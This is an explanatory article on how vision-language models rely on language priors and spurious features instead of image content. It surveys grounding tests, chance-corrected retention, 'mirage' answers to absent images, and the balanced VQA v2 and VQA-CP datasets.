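# Training multimodal models to answer from their input rather than from incidental correlations

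## What it means for a model to answer from its input

A multimodal model works with more than one kind of data, such as images and text. The most common type, the vision-language model, takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to read documents, interpret medical scans and answer questions about photographs. In each case the answer should depend on the image, but a model can often reach the right answer without it, by guessing from the wording of the question or from common knowledge. A model can also guess what an object is from its usual surroundings, which are part of the image but do not determine what the object is. A model that relies on such clues will do well on ordinary examples and fail on unusual ones, such as an abnormal finding in a scan.

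An answer is visually grounded when it depends on the part of the image that determines the correct answer. Researchers have tried to strengthen grounding by changing the training data, loss, reward or architecture. Accuracy alone does not show whether these changes work, because a model can answer correctly without relying on the relevant part of the image.

### How a vision-language model works

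A typical vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a connector converts those vectors into a form the language model can process, and the language model produces the answer. Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a standard example and appears in many experiments on this subject. Its encoder splits the image into patches with a stride of 14 pixels, and its connector merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one vector (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). An image of 448 by 448 pixels has 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, so the language model receives 256 vectors. These vectors, called visual tokens, sit in the same sequence as the words of the question. The newer Qwen3-VL keeps this three-part design (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

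The language model usually comes first. Developers train it on a very large amount of text and attach the vision encoder afterwards, so it starts out with a good deal of information about which answers tend to follow which questions. They then train the combined model on examples that each contain an image, a question and an answer. Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, write the loss for one example as follows, where a token is a word or a piece of a word:

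loss = − Σ log P(answer token j | earlier answer tokens, question, image)

Only the answer tokens count towards this sum. Developers mask the visual tokens out of the loss, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes, because the model does not have to generate them. The image therefore affects the loss only by changing the probabilities of the answer tokens. The loss does not measure which part of the image changed those probabilities, or whether the image changed them at all.

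### Why ordinary training does not favour the image

A model can rely on two kinds of clue instead of the content that determines the answer. One is the language prior, which is what the model would answer from the text alone, using word statistics and world knowledge. Dong and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of grass, where "green" is a safe answer whatever the picture shows. The other is the spurious feature, which predicts the answer in the training data but does not determine it. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network can learn to label grassy scenes "cow" and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Such a network does use the image, but it relies on the background rather than the animal.

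The cow example comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gave the general problem its usual name. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails under other conditions. In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified new images with this layout easily, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned locations instead of shapes. A test set with the same layout could not have exposed this, and more training data of the same kind would not have prevented it. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the same holds at scale, since cows spend most of their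 time on grass.

The training loss helps to explain why shortcuts persist. For a single example, the benefit of using the image is the loss without it minus the loss with it:

benefit = log P(answer | question, image) − log P(answer | question)

*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) uses this difference to measure how much an image contributes. Suppose the question alone gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, and adding the image raises it to 0.99. The loss falls by only 0.04. If the question alone had left four equally likely answers, an image that raised the correct one to 0.99 would have cut the loss by 1.38, over thirty times as much.

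Using the image can lower the average loss by at most the average KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between P(answer | question, image) and P(answer | question). When these two distributions are nearly the same for most examples, even perfect use of the image barely lowers the loss, and rare exceptions do little to change this. For example, if one banana in a thousand is not yellow, a model that always gives "yellow" a probability of 0.999 has an average loss of about 0.008 on questions about banana colour, and using the images could lower it by no more than that. Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy, the loss used here, encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

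This argument about incentives does not prove that a given model will ignore a given input. Some of the more direct evidence comes from robotics, where the neglected input is the text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports tests of OpenVLA-OFT, a model that reads a camera image and a written instruction and moves a simulated robot arm. In one set of tasks, a single scene supported ten different goals, so only the instruction identified the task. When the researchers replaced the instruction with one for another task, the robot carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. In another set, the arrangement of objects was enough to identify the task, and the robot followed the replaced instruction at most 1% of the time.

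Two results from the same experiments complicate this picture. A second robot model, π0.5, still followed 28% of the swapped instructions in the set where the layout revealed the task. And when the researchers painted a coloured square, a different colour for each task, onto every training image, the robot did not come to depend on it. It still followed 92% of conflicting instructions, against 93% for a control without the square. According to the paper, the base model could already use instructions, and so learned to fit the data through them before the square could matter. When either of two clues is sufficient, a model can neglect one, but which one it adopts depends partly on which it can already use. A vision-language model built on a finished language model can already use text, which plausibly makes it favour text over the image.

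### Sensitivity and invariance

A model that answers from its input should change its answer when relevant content changes (sensitivity) and keep it when only irrelevant content changes (invariance). Which content is relevant depends on the question. Moving a banana from a table to a lawn should not affect the answer to "What colour is the banana?", but it should affect the answer to "Where is the banana?"

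Invariance and sensitivity are each easy to achieve alone. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures them separately for models that score how well a caption fits an image. Its invariance error is the average change in the score when a paraphrase replaces the caption. Its sensitivity measure is the average drop in the score when the replacement has the wrong object, colour or number. A model that gave every caption the same score would have a perfect invariance error of zero, but it would be useless because its scores wouldn't distinguish correct captions from wrong ones.

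Neither requirement rules out the use of priors. An image rarely settles by itself what is in the scene, and *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) sets out the standard Bayesian account, in which an observer needs prior knowledge to choose among the scenes that could have produced the same image. For two candidate answers, the rule is:

odds after seeing the image = prior odds × likelihood ratio

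The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the image is under one answer than under the other. Suppose the bird on a pirate's shoulder is nine times as likely to be a parrot as an eagle. A sharp photograph of an eagle might be 99 times as probable if the bird is an eagle, which makes the odds 99 to 9 and the probability of an eagle 92%. A badly blurred photograph of the same bird might be only twice as probable if it is an eagle. The odds are then 9 to 2 in favour of a parrot, so "parrot" is the better answer even though it is wrong here.

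Models rely more on their priors as images get worse. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested eleven open models on images that contradict expectations, including a pirate with an eagle. In ten of the eleven, a clearer image made the model more likely to give the answer the image supported, and a stronger prior made it less likely. The effect of clarity also appeared in three frontier models. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, paired images with text passages that supported a different answer. They predicted each model's preference by adding its prior to the weighted evidence from the passage and the image, all measured as log-odds. This sum explained 69 to 86% of the variance on combinations of blur and text noise held out from the fit. The models are "biased" in that these evidence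 weights differ from those of an ideal observer.

The direction of the shift is therefore reasonable, but its size often is not. Relying on a prior is an error when the prior outweighs clear evidence against it. On undegraded images, the models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested still preferred the expected answer in 18 to 36% of conflicts. Image clarity and prior strength together explained little of the variation between conflicts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a milder version of the same error, using photographs of objects in the wrong colour, such as a purple banana. All six models tested were 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour shown when asked about "the banana" instead of "the object", even when the colour was perfectly clear.

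An unchanged answer is therefore hard to interpret. If a researcher blurs an image and the model gives the same answer, the model may never have used the image. But the blur may also have left enough evidence to justify the answer, as Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, ran into this problem on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. Deleting 75% of the visual tokens at random lowered two models' accuracy by only about 3%. The deleted tokens may have been redundant, or coarse visual cues or regularities in the language may have been enough to answer the questions. But removing the image completely lowered accuracy to near chance, so the models had been using something in it.

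### Two tests of whether a model uses the image

The image-removal test measures how much accuracy remains when a model answers the same questions with the image missing or blank. It also serves as a control in training experiments. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), for example, pairs every condition that includes images with a "blind" one that has the same model and text but no images. A related control, blind training, removes the images during training and restores them for the test, to measure how much of an improvement a model could have learned without them. The image-removal test can detect reliance on the text but not on a spurious visual feature, such as the grass in a picture of a cow, because removing the image removes that feature too.

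A counterfactual pair gets around this by changing the relevant fact and keeping everything else. It consists of two images with the same question, which differ in one fact that changes the correct answer. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, draw plots of labelled points and ask for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. In one plot the lowest point, K8, lies at (−1, −1). In its twin K8 lies at (6, −1), so it is still the lowest point but the correct answer has changed from −1 to 6. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs on which a model answers both questions correctly:

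pair accuracy = (number of pairs with both answers correct) / (number of pairs)

A model that ignores the image and always picks its most probable answer scores zero on this measure. The question is the same for both images in a pair, so the model gives the same answer twice, and no answer is correct for both images. The same model could still be right on half of the images under ordinary accuracy. If it instead chose at random between the two correct answers, it would get both right in up to a quarter of pairs.

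Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model in its family, on 197 pairs of images. One image in each pair was normal, and the other was edited to change a count, for example by giving an ostrich three legs. The model answered correctly on 138 of the normal images (70%) but on only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit. Its pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both images answered correctly, was therefore at most 3% (6 of 197).

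Pair accuracy measures only sensitivity. Testing invariance requires pairs in which the image changes but the correct answer does not, and a model that ignores the image can answer both items in such a pair correctly. Ye and colleagues therefore include both types of pair in their training data, aiming for answers that "follow relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones."

### Correcting for chance

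Counterfactual pairs are expensive to make, and most existing benchmarks have none, so the image-removal test remains the more common choice. The simplest way to report it is to divide accuracy without the image by accuracy with it. On multiple-choice questions this ratio is misleading, because a model with no information at all still gets some answers right by guessing. Ye and colleagues subtract the chance level from both numbers:

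retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

For a question with k options, chance is 1/k, averaged over the benchmark. A retention of 1 means that removing the image cost nothing, and a retention of 0 means that it cost everything above guessing. Ye and colleagues applied the formula to Qwen2.5-VL-3B before giving the model any further training, with these results on multiple-choice questions:

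| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Uncorrected ratio | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMMU | 0.506 | 0.413 | 0.263 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MathVista | 0.725 | 0.512 | 0.332 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| MMVP | 0.660 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 0.554 | 0.261 | 0.269 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

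Without images, the model kept more than four fifths of its raw accuracy on both BLINK, a test of visual perception, and MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. But BLINK has a higher chance level, so correcting for guessing changes its result more. On BLINK, the model beat guessing by 0.116 (0.493 − 0.377) with images and by only 0.032 (0.409 − 0.377) without them, so it kept about 27% of its advantage over guessing. On MathVerse, the advantage was 0.205 with images and 0.134 without them, so it kept roughly two thirds.

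The correction becomes imprecise when a model barely beats chance even with the image, because the formula then divides by a small number. The 95% interval for BLINK runs from 0.09 to 0.45, although it still does not overlap with the interval for MathVerse, which runs from 0.57 to 0.74. The result also depends on choosing the right chance level. Retention on HallusionBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about misleading images, is 0.79 if the chance level is set to zero, as for open-ended questions, and −0.26 if it is set to one half.

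## How much current models depend on the image

Leading commercial models can keep much of their benchmark accuracy without the images. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran standard benchmarks with the images left out. They also asked models about images that did not exist, to see whether the models would point this out.

### Answers about images that do not exist

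For the first test, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, number plates and paintings, and named the set Phantom-0. Each question refers to an image, as in "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", but the prompt neither includes one nor mentions that it is missing. GPT-5 judged whether each answer noted the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The researchers call an answer that does neither a mirage. The models they tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342". When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

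The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. Adding an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, as benchmark prompts commonly do, raised most models' rates to between 90 and 100%. The same models noticed missing images more often in the companies' chat products than through developer interfaces, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" removed the difference. Mirages therefore seem to occur partly because models don't question what the user has implied. This matters when an upload fails. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, and the answers leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. The mirage rate measures whether a model notices a missing image, not how much it uses an image it receives.

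*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) repeated the test on ten other base models, using blank or unrelated images instead of leaving the image out, and found mirage rates of 45 to 88%. Training the models to decline such questions cut the rates to between 3 and 18%. The remaining mirages came from wrong images of the right type, such as a scan that did not belong to the question. The trained models also declined some questions with valid images.

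### Benchmark accuracy without images

In the second test, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos. Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without this visual input by its accuracy with it, and called the result the mirage score. The score averaged 70 to 80% per model. It ranged from 60 to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

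The mirage score does not correct for chance. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 75% on it with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%.

For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions each model answered correctly without images, so retention can be calculated. Chance accuracy is 25% on MMMU-Pro (university subjects), which had four options per question, and 20% on MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy), which had five.

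| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Uncorrected ratio | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
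| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Without images, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept roughly half of their advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for tests of visual understanding. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the three with images, kept only a quarter to a third. These counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them in every case. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% on MicroVQA without images and gained 37 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 38% without images and gained 40 points.

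Even high retention would not prove that a model ignores images. A doctor might guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and symptoms, and still read the scan when there is one. Asadi and colleagues write that they do not claim models never use images. They conclude that accuracy on these benchmarks cannot distinguish a model that reads the image from one that guesses well.

Their most striking experiment supports that conclusion. They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's held-out test questions, the model beat all the frontier models tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can only have used regularities in the questions and answer options, so a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence of skill at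 reading X-rays. But the experiment is much weaker evidence about whether the frontier models used the X-rays, because the small model had trained on questions from the same source, an advantage that the radiologists, at least, did not have.

Benchmark developers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess, and on MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of 30 subject categories. Screening by guessing can therefore miss questions that a model can answer without the image. The researchers suggest that the model reasons differently when it behaves as if an image were present. That is possible, but they tested only one model and one wording of the instruction, and the instruction may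 just have made the model more cautious.

### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The evaluator then deletes every question that any model got right and compares the models, with images, on the rest. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of MicroVQA.

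Luck could account for many of these deletions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − (4/5)³ = 49% of the questions, or 58% with four options. Real models do not guess independently, but many of the deleted questions may still have been good tests of vision. The deletions also depend on which models are used, so scores on question sets cleaned with different models are not comparable.

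The cleaned benchmarks provide evidence that models use images. All three models had got the remaining MMMU-Pro questions wrong without images, but they scored 67 to 73% on them with images. A model that ignored the images would mostly have repeated its wrong answers. The models scored 39 to 52% on MedXpertQA-MM but only 15 to 23% on MicroVQA, about what random guessing would achieve. The MicroVQA result is hard to interpret, because removing the questions that models could answer without images leaves the hardest questions and those whose wording suggests a wrong answer.

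### Images that contradict expectations

A more direct test of whether a model relies on an image is to supply one that contradicts a familiar fact. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard, then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered images their average accuracy was 17%, and on three-legged birds it was 1%. About 76% of all answers matched the familiar fact instead of the image.

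The models did use these images to some extent. When Vo and colleagues masked out the background, leaving only the part to be counted, accuracy rose by 21 points. When they added the subject's name to the image, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. Both results suggest that the models recognised the subject from the image and then gave the number usually associated with it. The image-removal test would not detect this, because the misleading clue is in the image.

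Later commercial models seem less prone to this error, though the tests differ. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) used diagrams of software designs, some of which contradicted common knowledge. Eight open models averaged about 69% on diagrams that matched expectations and 36% on those that did not. Quadrupling the area of the images left this gap at 33 points, so poor legibility was probably not the cause. For the GPT-5.4 family, the gap was at most 2 points on all but the smallest images. On those it was about 12 points, mainly because GPT-5.4 Mini's results were unstable.

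Vankadaru and DuTell tested which part of an image GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rely on. They cropped pictures such as the pirate with an eagle to either the unexpected object or a random area of the same size. The models kept the answer the image supported in 83 to 91% of cases when the crop showed the object, but in only 30 to 51% when it showed a random area. Their answers in these conflicts therefore depended largely on the relevant object, as visual grounding requires.

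### Whether visual evidence is missing or outweighed

When a model calls a blue banana yellow, the colour may not have reached the language model in a usable form, or the language model may have received that information and still given the usual answer. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They studied ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including versions of LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, mainly on 493 images of objects in unusual colours.

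Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' main evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. A tenth of the way through each network, probes could already identify the colour with a score above 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes' confidence was almost the same whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". They also report that success correlated strongly (0.85 across seven models) with the gap between the two answers' scores in the last layer. This correlation adds little, because the gap in the last layer largely determines the answer.

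The researchers then tried to change the answers by altering the model's activations. While a model processed the blue banana, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from a picture of a yellow banana. This switched 60 to 84% of outputs from the colour shown to the usual colour. Replacing only the activations at the final token almost never did so. The experiment confirms that visual information at that layer affects the answer. It doesn't show that failures come from how the model weighs that information, because activations from a yellow banana could hardly correct a wrong answer of "yellow". Separately, pushing activations towards the altered image raised accuracy by at most 3.8 points.

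Zhou and colleagues found more mixed results for counting, using pairs drawn from Vo and colleagues' images. When Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual count instead of the true one, a probe on at least one middle layer assigned the true count a probability above one half in 50% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 63% for the 7-billion-parameter model. In those cases, evidence for the true count was present but outweighed. In the others, it may have been missing or in a form the probe could not read.

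Even when the evidence is present, it can be hard to make a model use it. In their eleven open models, Vankadaru and DuTell identified the 20 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the sequence) that contributed most to the answer supported by the image. Removing these heads changed some correct answers to those expected from the prior, but amplifying them corrected only 12 to 33% of the cases in which the models had followed the prior. Sharpening the object or cropping the image to it did not help the open models.

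Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* that models fail specifically at rejecting the plausible alternative. One of their pictures shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model must complete the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." They tested four small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and two versions of LLaVA-OneVision 1.5). When the models gave the wrong word that the text suggested, they usually still answered "yes" to questions like "Are the women playing soccer?" but correctly answered "no" to questions like "Are the women playing volleyball?" only 16 to 30% of the time. A tendency to say "yes" would produce much the same pattern, since the correct answer was "yes" to every question about a true fact and "no" to every question about a false one. Even when the models completed the caption correctly,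 they rejected the false alternative only 53 to 61% of the time.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text without using visual representations. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that is not there and answers from that. Rewriting questions to remove verbal clues could prevent only the first kind.

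They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They then rephrased questions until the same image yielded both a mirage-like and a normal response, and trained probes to tell the two apart. Against a chance level of 50%, linear probes for Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B reached 72 to 75% on VQA-RAD and 57 to 68% on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. A classifier given only the text of the responses reached about 60% on VQA-RAD.

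To explain why the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, the researchers measured how much the question alone helps Ovis2.5-2B:

benefit of the question = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

This averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Because the model still produced many mirages on VQA-RAD, where the wording of the questions did not help it on average, Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that these mirages came from imagined images. They present this as a hypothesis, and there are good reasons to be cautious about it. A model would count as mirage-like if it read a normal X-ray correctly and also assumed a normal X-ray when given no image. Under the hypothesis, we would also expect probes to work better when trained only on questions that people judge to need the image, but they did not.

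### Whether larger models do worse

A larger language model has learned more facts about the world, so its expectations might be harder to overcome. *Bigger Is Not Better* (Grob, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models relied more on language priors across six model families, tested on three benchmarks of images that defy expectations, such as a dog with five legs. Probes again found the visual information inside the models.

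Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found the opposite in two of the three model families they compared. The share of images on which the last layer favoured the colour shown rose from 58% to 87% between the 8-billion and 26-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2, and from 75% to 96% between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL. In LLaVA-1.5 it stayed at 91%. The size of the improvement is uncertain. In their steering experiment, the smaller InternVL2 model was 84% accurate on similar images before any intervention, so the 58% may partly reflect how they read the answer from the last layer.

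The prompt can also change how much a large model relies on what it learned in training rather than on the image. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) added 16 worked examples to each prompt. Accuracy on counterfactual images rose by 27 points for a model with 235 billion parameters and by 15 points for one with 32 billion, while accuracy on real images barely changed. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less. The larger models could evidently use the image in many of the cases they had been getting wrong.

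On ordinary benchmarks, larger models usually do better. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 families on eight benchmarks. They compared every pair of models within a family on each question category with at least 20 items. The smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). Some of these reversals are probably noise, since only 133 were statistically significant even before correcting for the number of comparisons.

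The reversals were most common on BLINK, a test of visual perception, at 14% of comparisons. On its jigsaw task, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 84% and a 30-billion version scored 60%, although the larger model activates only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. Jigsaw puzzles do not set an image against common knowledge, so these results do not support the explanation that larger models have stronger priors. Together, the four studies show no consistent effect of size. A larger model may have both stronger priors and more accurate vision, and which of these matters more appears to vary with the model family and the test.

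### Errors of the newest models

The most recent models still make elementary visual mistakes, but much less often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with images. The five most reliable models (GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon) answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter score, which required a model to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. In the vision category, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90% and Claude Fable 5.2, the best Anthropic model, scored 62%.

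Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). The figures mostly describe the weaker models, because they pool all 18 models and the five best produced less than a tenth of the failures. An AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, classified one failed response for each question and model. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share of perception errors at 72%. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the questions are not a random sample of easy tasks. But among the candidate questions, people found the visual ones easiest and the mathematical ones hardest, and the order was reversed for the models.

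Models responded to the familiar version of a question in only 8% of wrong answers, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a changed condition. In tests by Vo and colleagues, 76% of answers matched the familiar fact, but every image in those tests was designed to contradict an expectation, and most questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are not. The label "visual perception" also does not distinguish between evidence that never reached the language model and evidence that reached it but went unused.

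Longer reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon much less on visual questions than on mathematical and algorithmic ones. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the model's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by only 3 points on visual questions, compared with 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic ones.

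## Balanced questions and question-only models in visual question answering

Visual question answering became a standard research task when *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced a dataset of about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. Over the next five years, most systems treated the task as classification. A network encoded the image and the question, combined them, and chose one of the few thousand most common answers. These systems contained no large language model, so their language prior came mainly from the training questions. Researchers could therefore measure the prior by counting answers, and they tried to remove it by changing either the data or the loss.

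### Pairing each question with a second image

Many answers in the first dataset, now called VQA v1, were easy to guess from the question alone. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest of the question gave an accuracy of 87%. One reason is that people could see the image while they wrote the questions, so they tended to ask about a clock tower, for example, only when the image contained one.

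Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the dataset would not have fixed this, because a model could still often predict the answer from the question's wording. The answer was "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". The same question needs different answers for different images. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already done this for yes-or-no questions about clipart, using pairs of scenes with opposite answers.

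Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to photographs and to all types of question. For each question, they used features from an image-recognition network to find the 24 photographs most similar to the original. A worker then chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other people answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, almost twice as many as VQA v1.

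The balancing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, in some cases because it would have to show something rare, such as a banana that is not yellow. Some of the strongest priors therefore stayed in the dataset. For about 9% of the questions, the most common answer was the same for both images.

Goyal and colleagues then trained and tested several models on the old and new data. These included a basic model, a question-only model with a similar design that received no image, and MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA challenge.

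| Model | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained on half of v2, tested on v2 | Trained on all of v2, tested on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| Basic model with images | 54.4% | 47.6% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

Every model lost 6 to 7 points when the test questions became balanced. The third and fourth columns show whether balanced training data helped. Half of v2 is about as large as v1, so switching from v1 to half of v2 changes the data's balance but not its size. This switch raised the basic model's accuracy by 1.7 points and the question-only model's by less than 0.1, so almost all of the gain required images. Doubling the data then added 2.4 points to the basic model but also 1.5 to the question-only model. Well over half of that second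 gain could therefore have come from learning the questions better.

The pairs also directly tested whether a model's answers depended on the image. HieCoAtt's pair accuracy was 13.5% after training on v1 and 17.7% after training on v2, while the share of pairs on which it gave the same answer for both images fell from 59.9% to 49.4%. Balanced data therefore made the model respond more to the image, but it still failed to distinguish the images in about half of the pairs.

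### Changing the answers between training and test

VQA v2 has similar answer distributions in training and test, so any prior that remained after balancing still helps a model's score. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage by splitting the data differently. They merged the training and validation questions and grouped them by question type (the first few words) and correct answer. "What colour is the dog?" and "What colour is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white". They assigned each whole group to either training or test, so an answer that is common for a question type in training should not be correct for that type in test.

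VQA-CP, short for "changing priors", re-splits each VQA dataset so that the frequencies of answers to each type of question differ between training and test. In VQA-CP v2, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in test. When a question type has only two likely answers, the split roughly reverses their frequencies. The training and test images come from the same collection, and about 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in training. A model that had learned to recognise colours and sports should therefore still do well on the test questions.

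Agrawal and colleagues trained each model separately on the two datasets, with these results:

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question only | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Basic model with images | 51.6% | 19.7% |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% |

The first row would be zero on VQA-CP if the annotators had always agreed. MCB's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 78% to 41%, which is worse than chance, so it was often following the training prior to the wrong answer. Its accuracy on "other" questions, whose answers are not yes, no or a number, fell less, from 52% to 41%. MCB also beat the question-only model by 20 points on VQA-CP, so it was using the images, but the prior often outweighed them.

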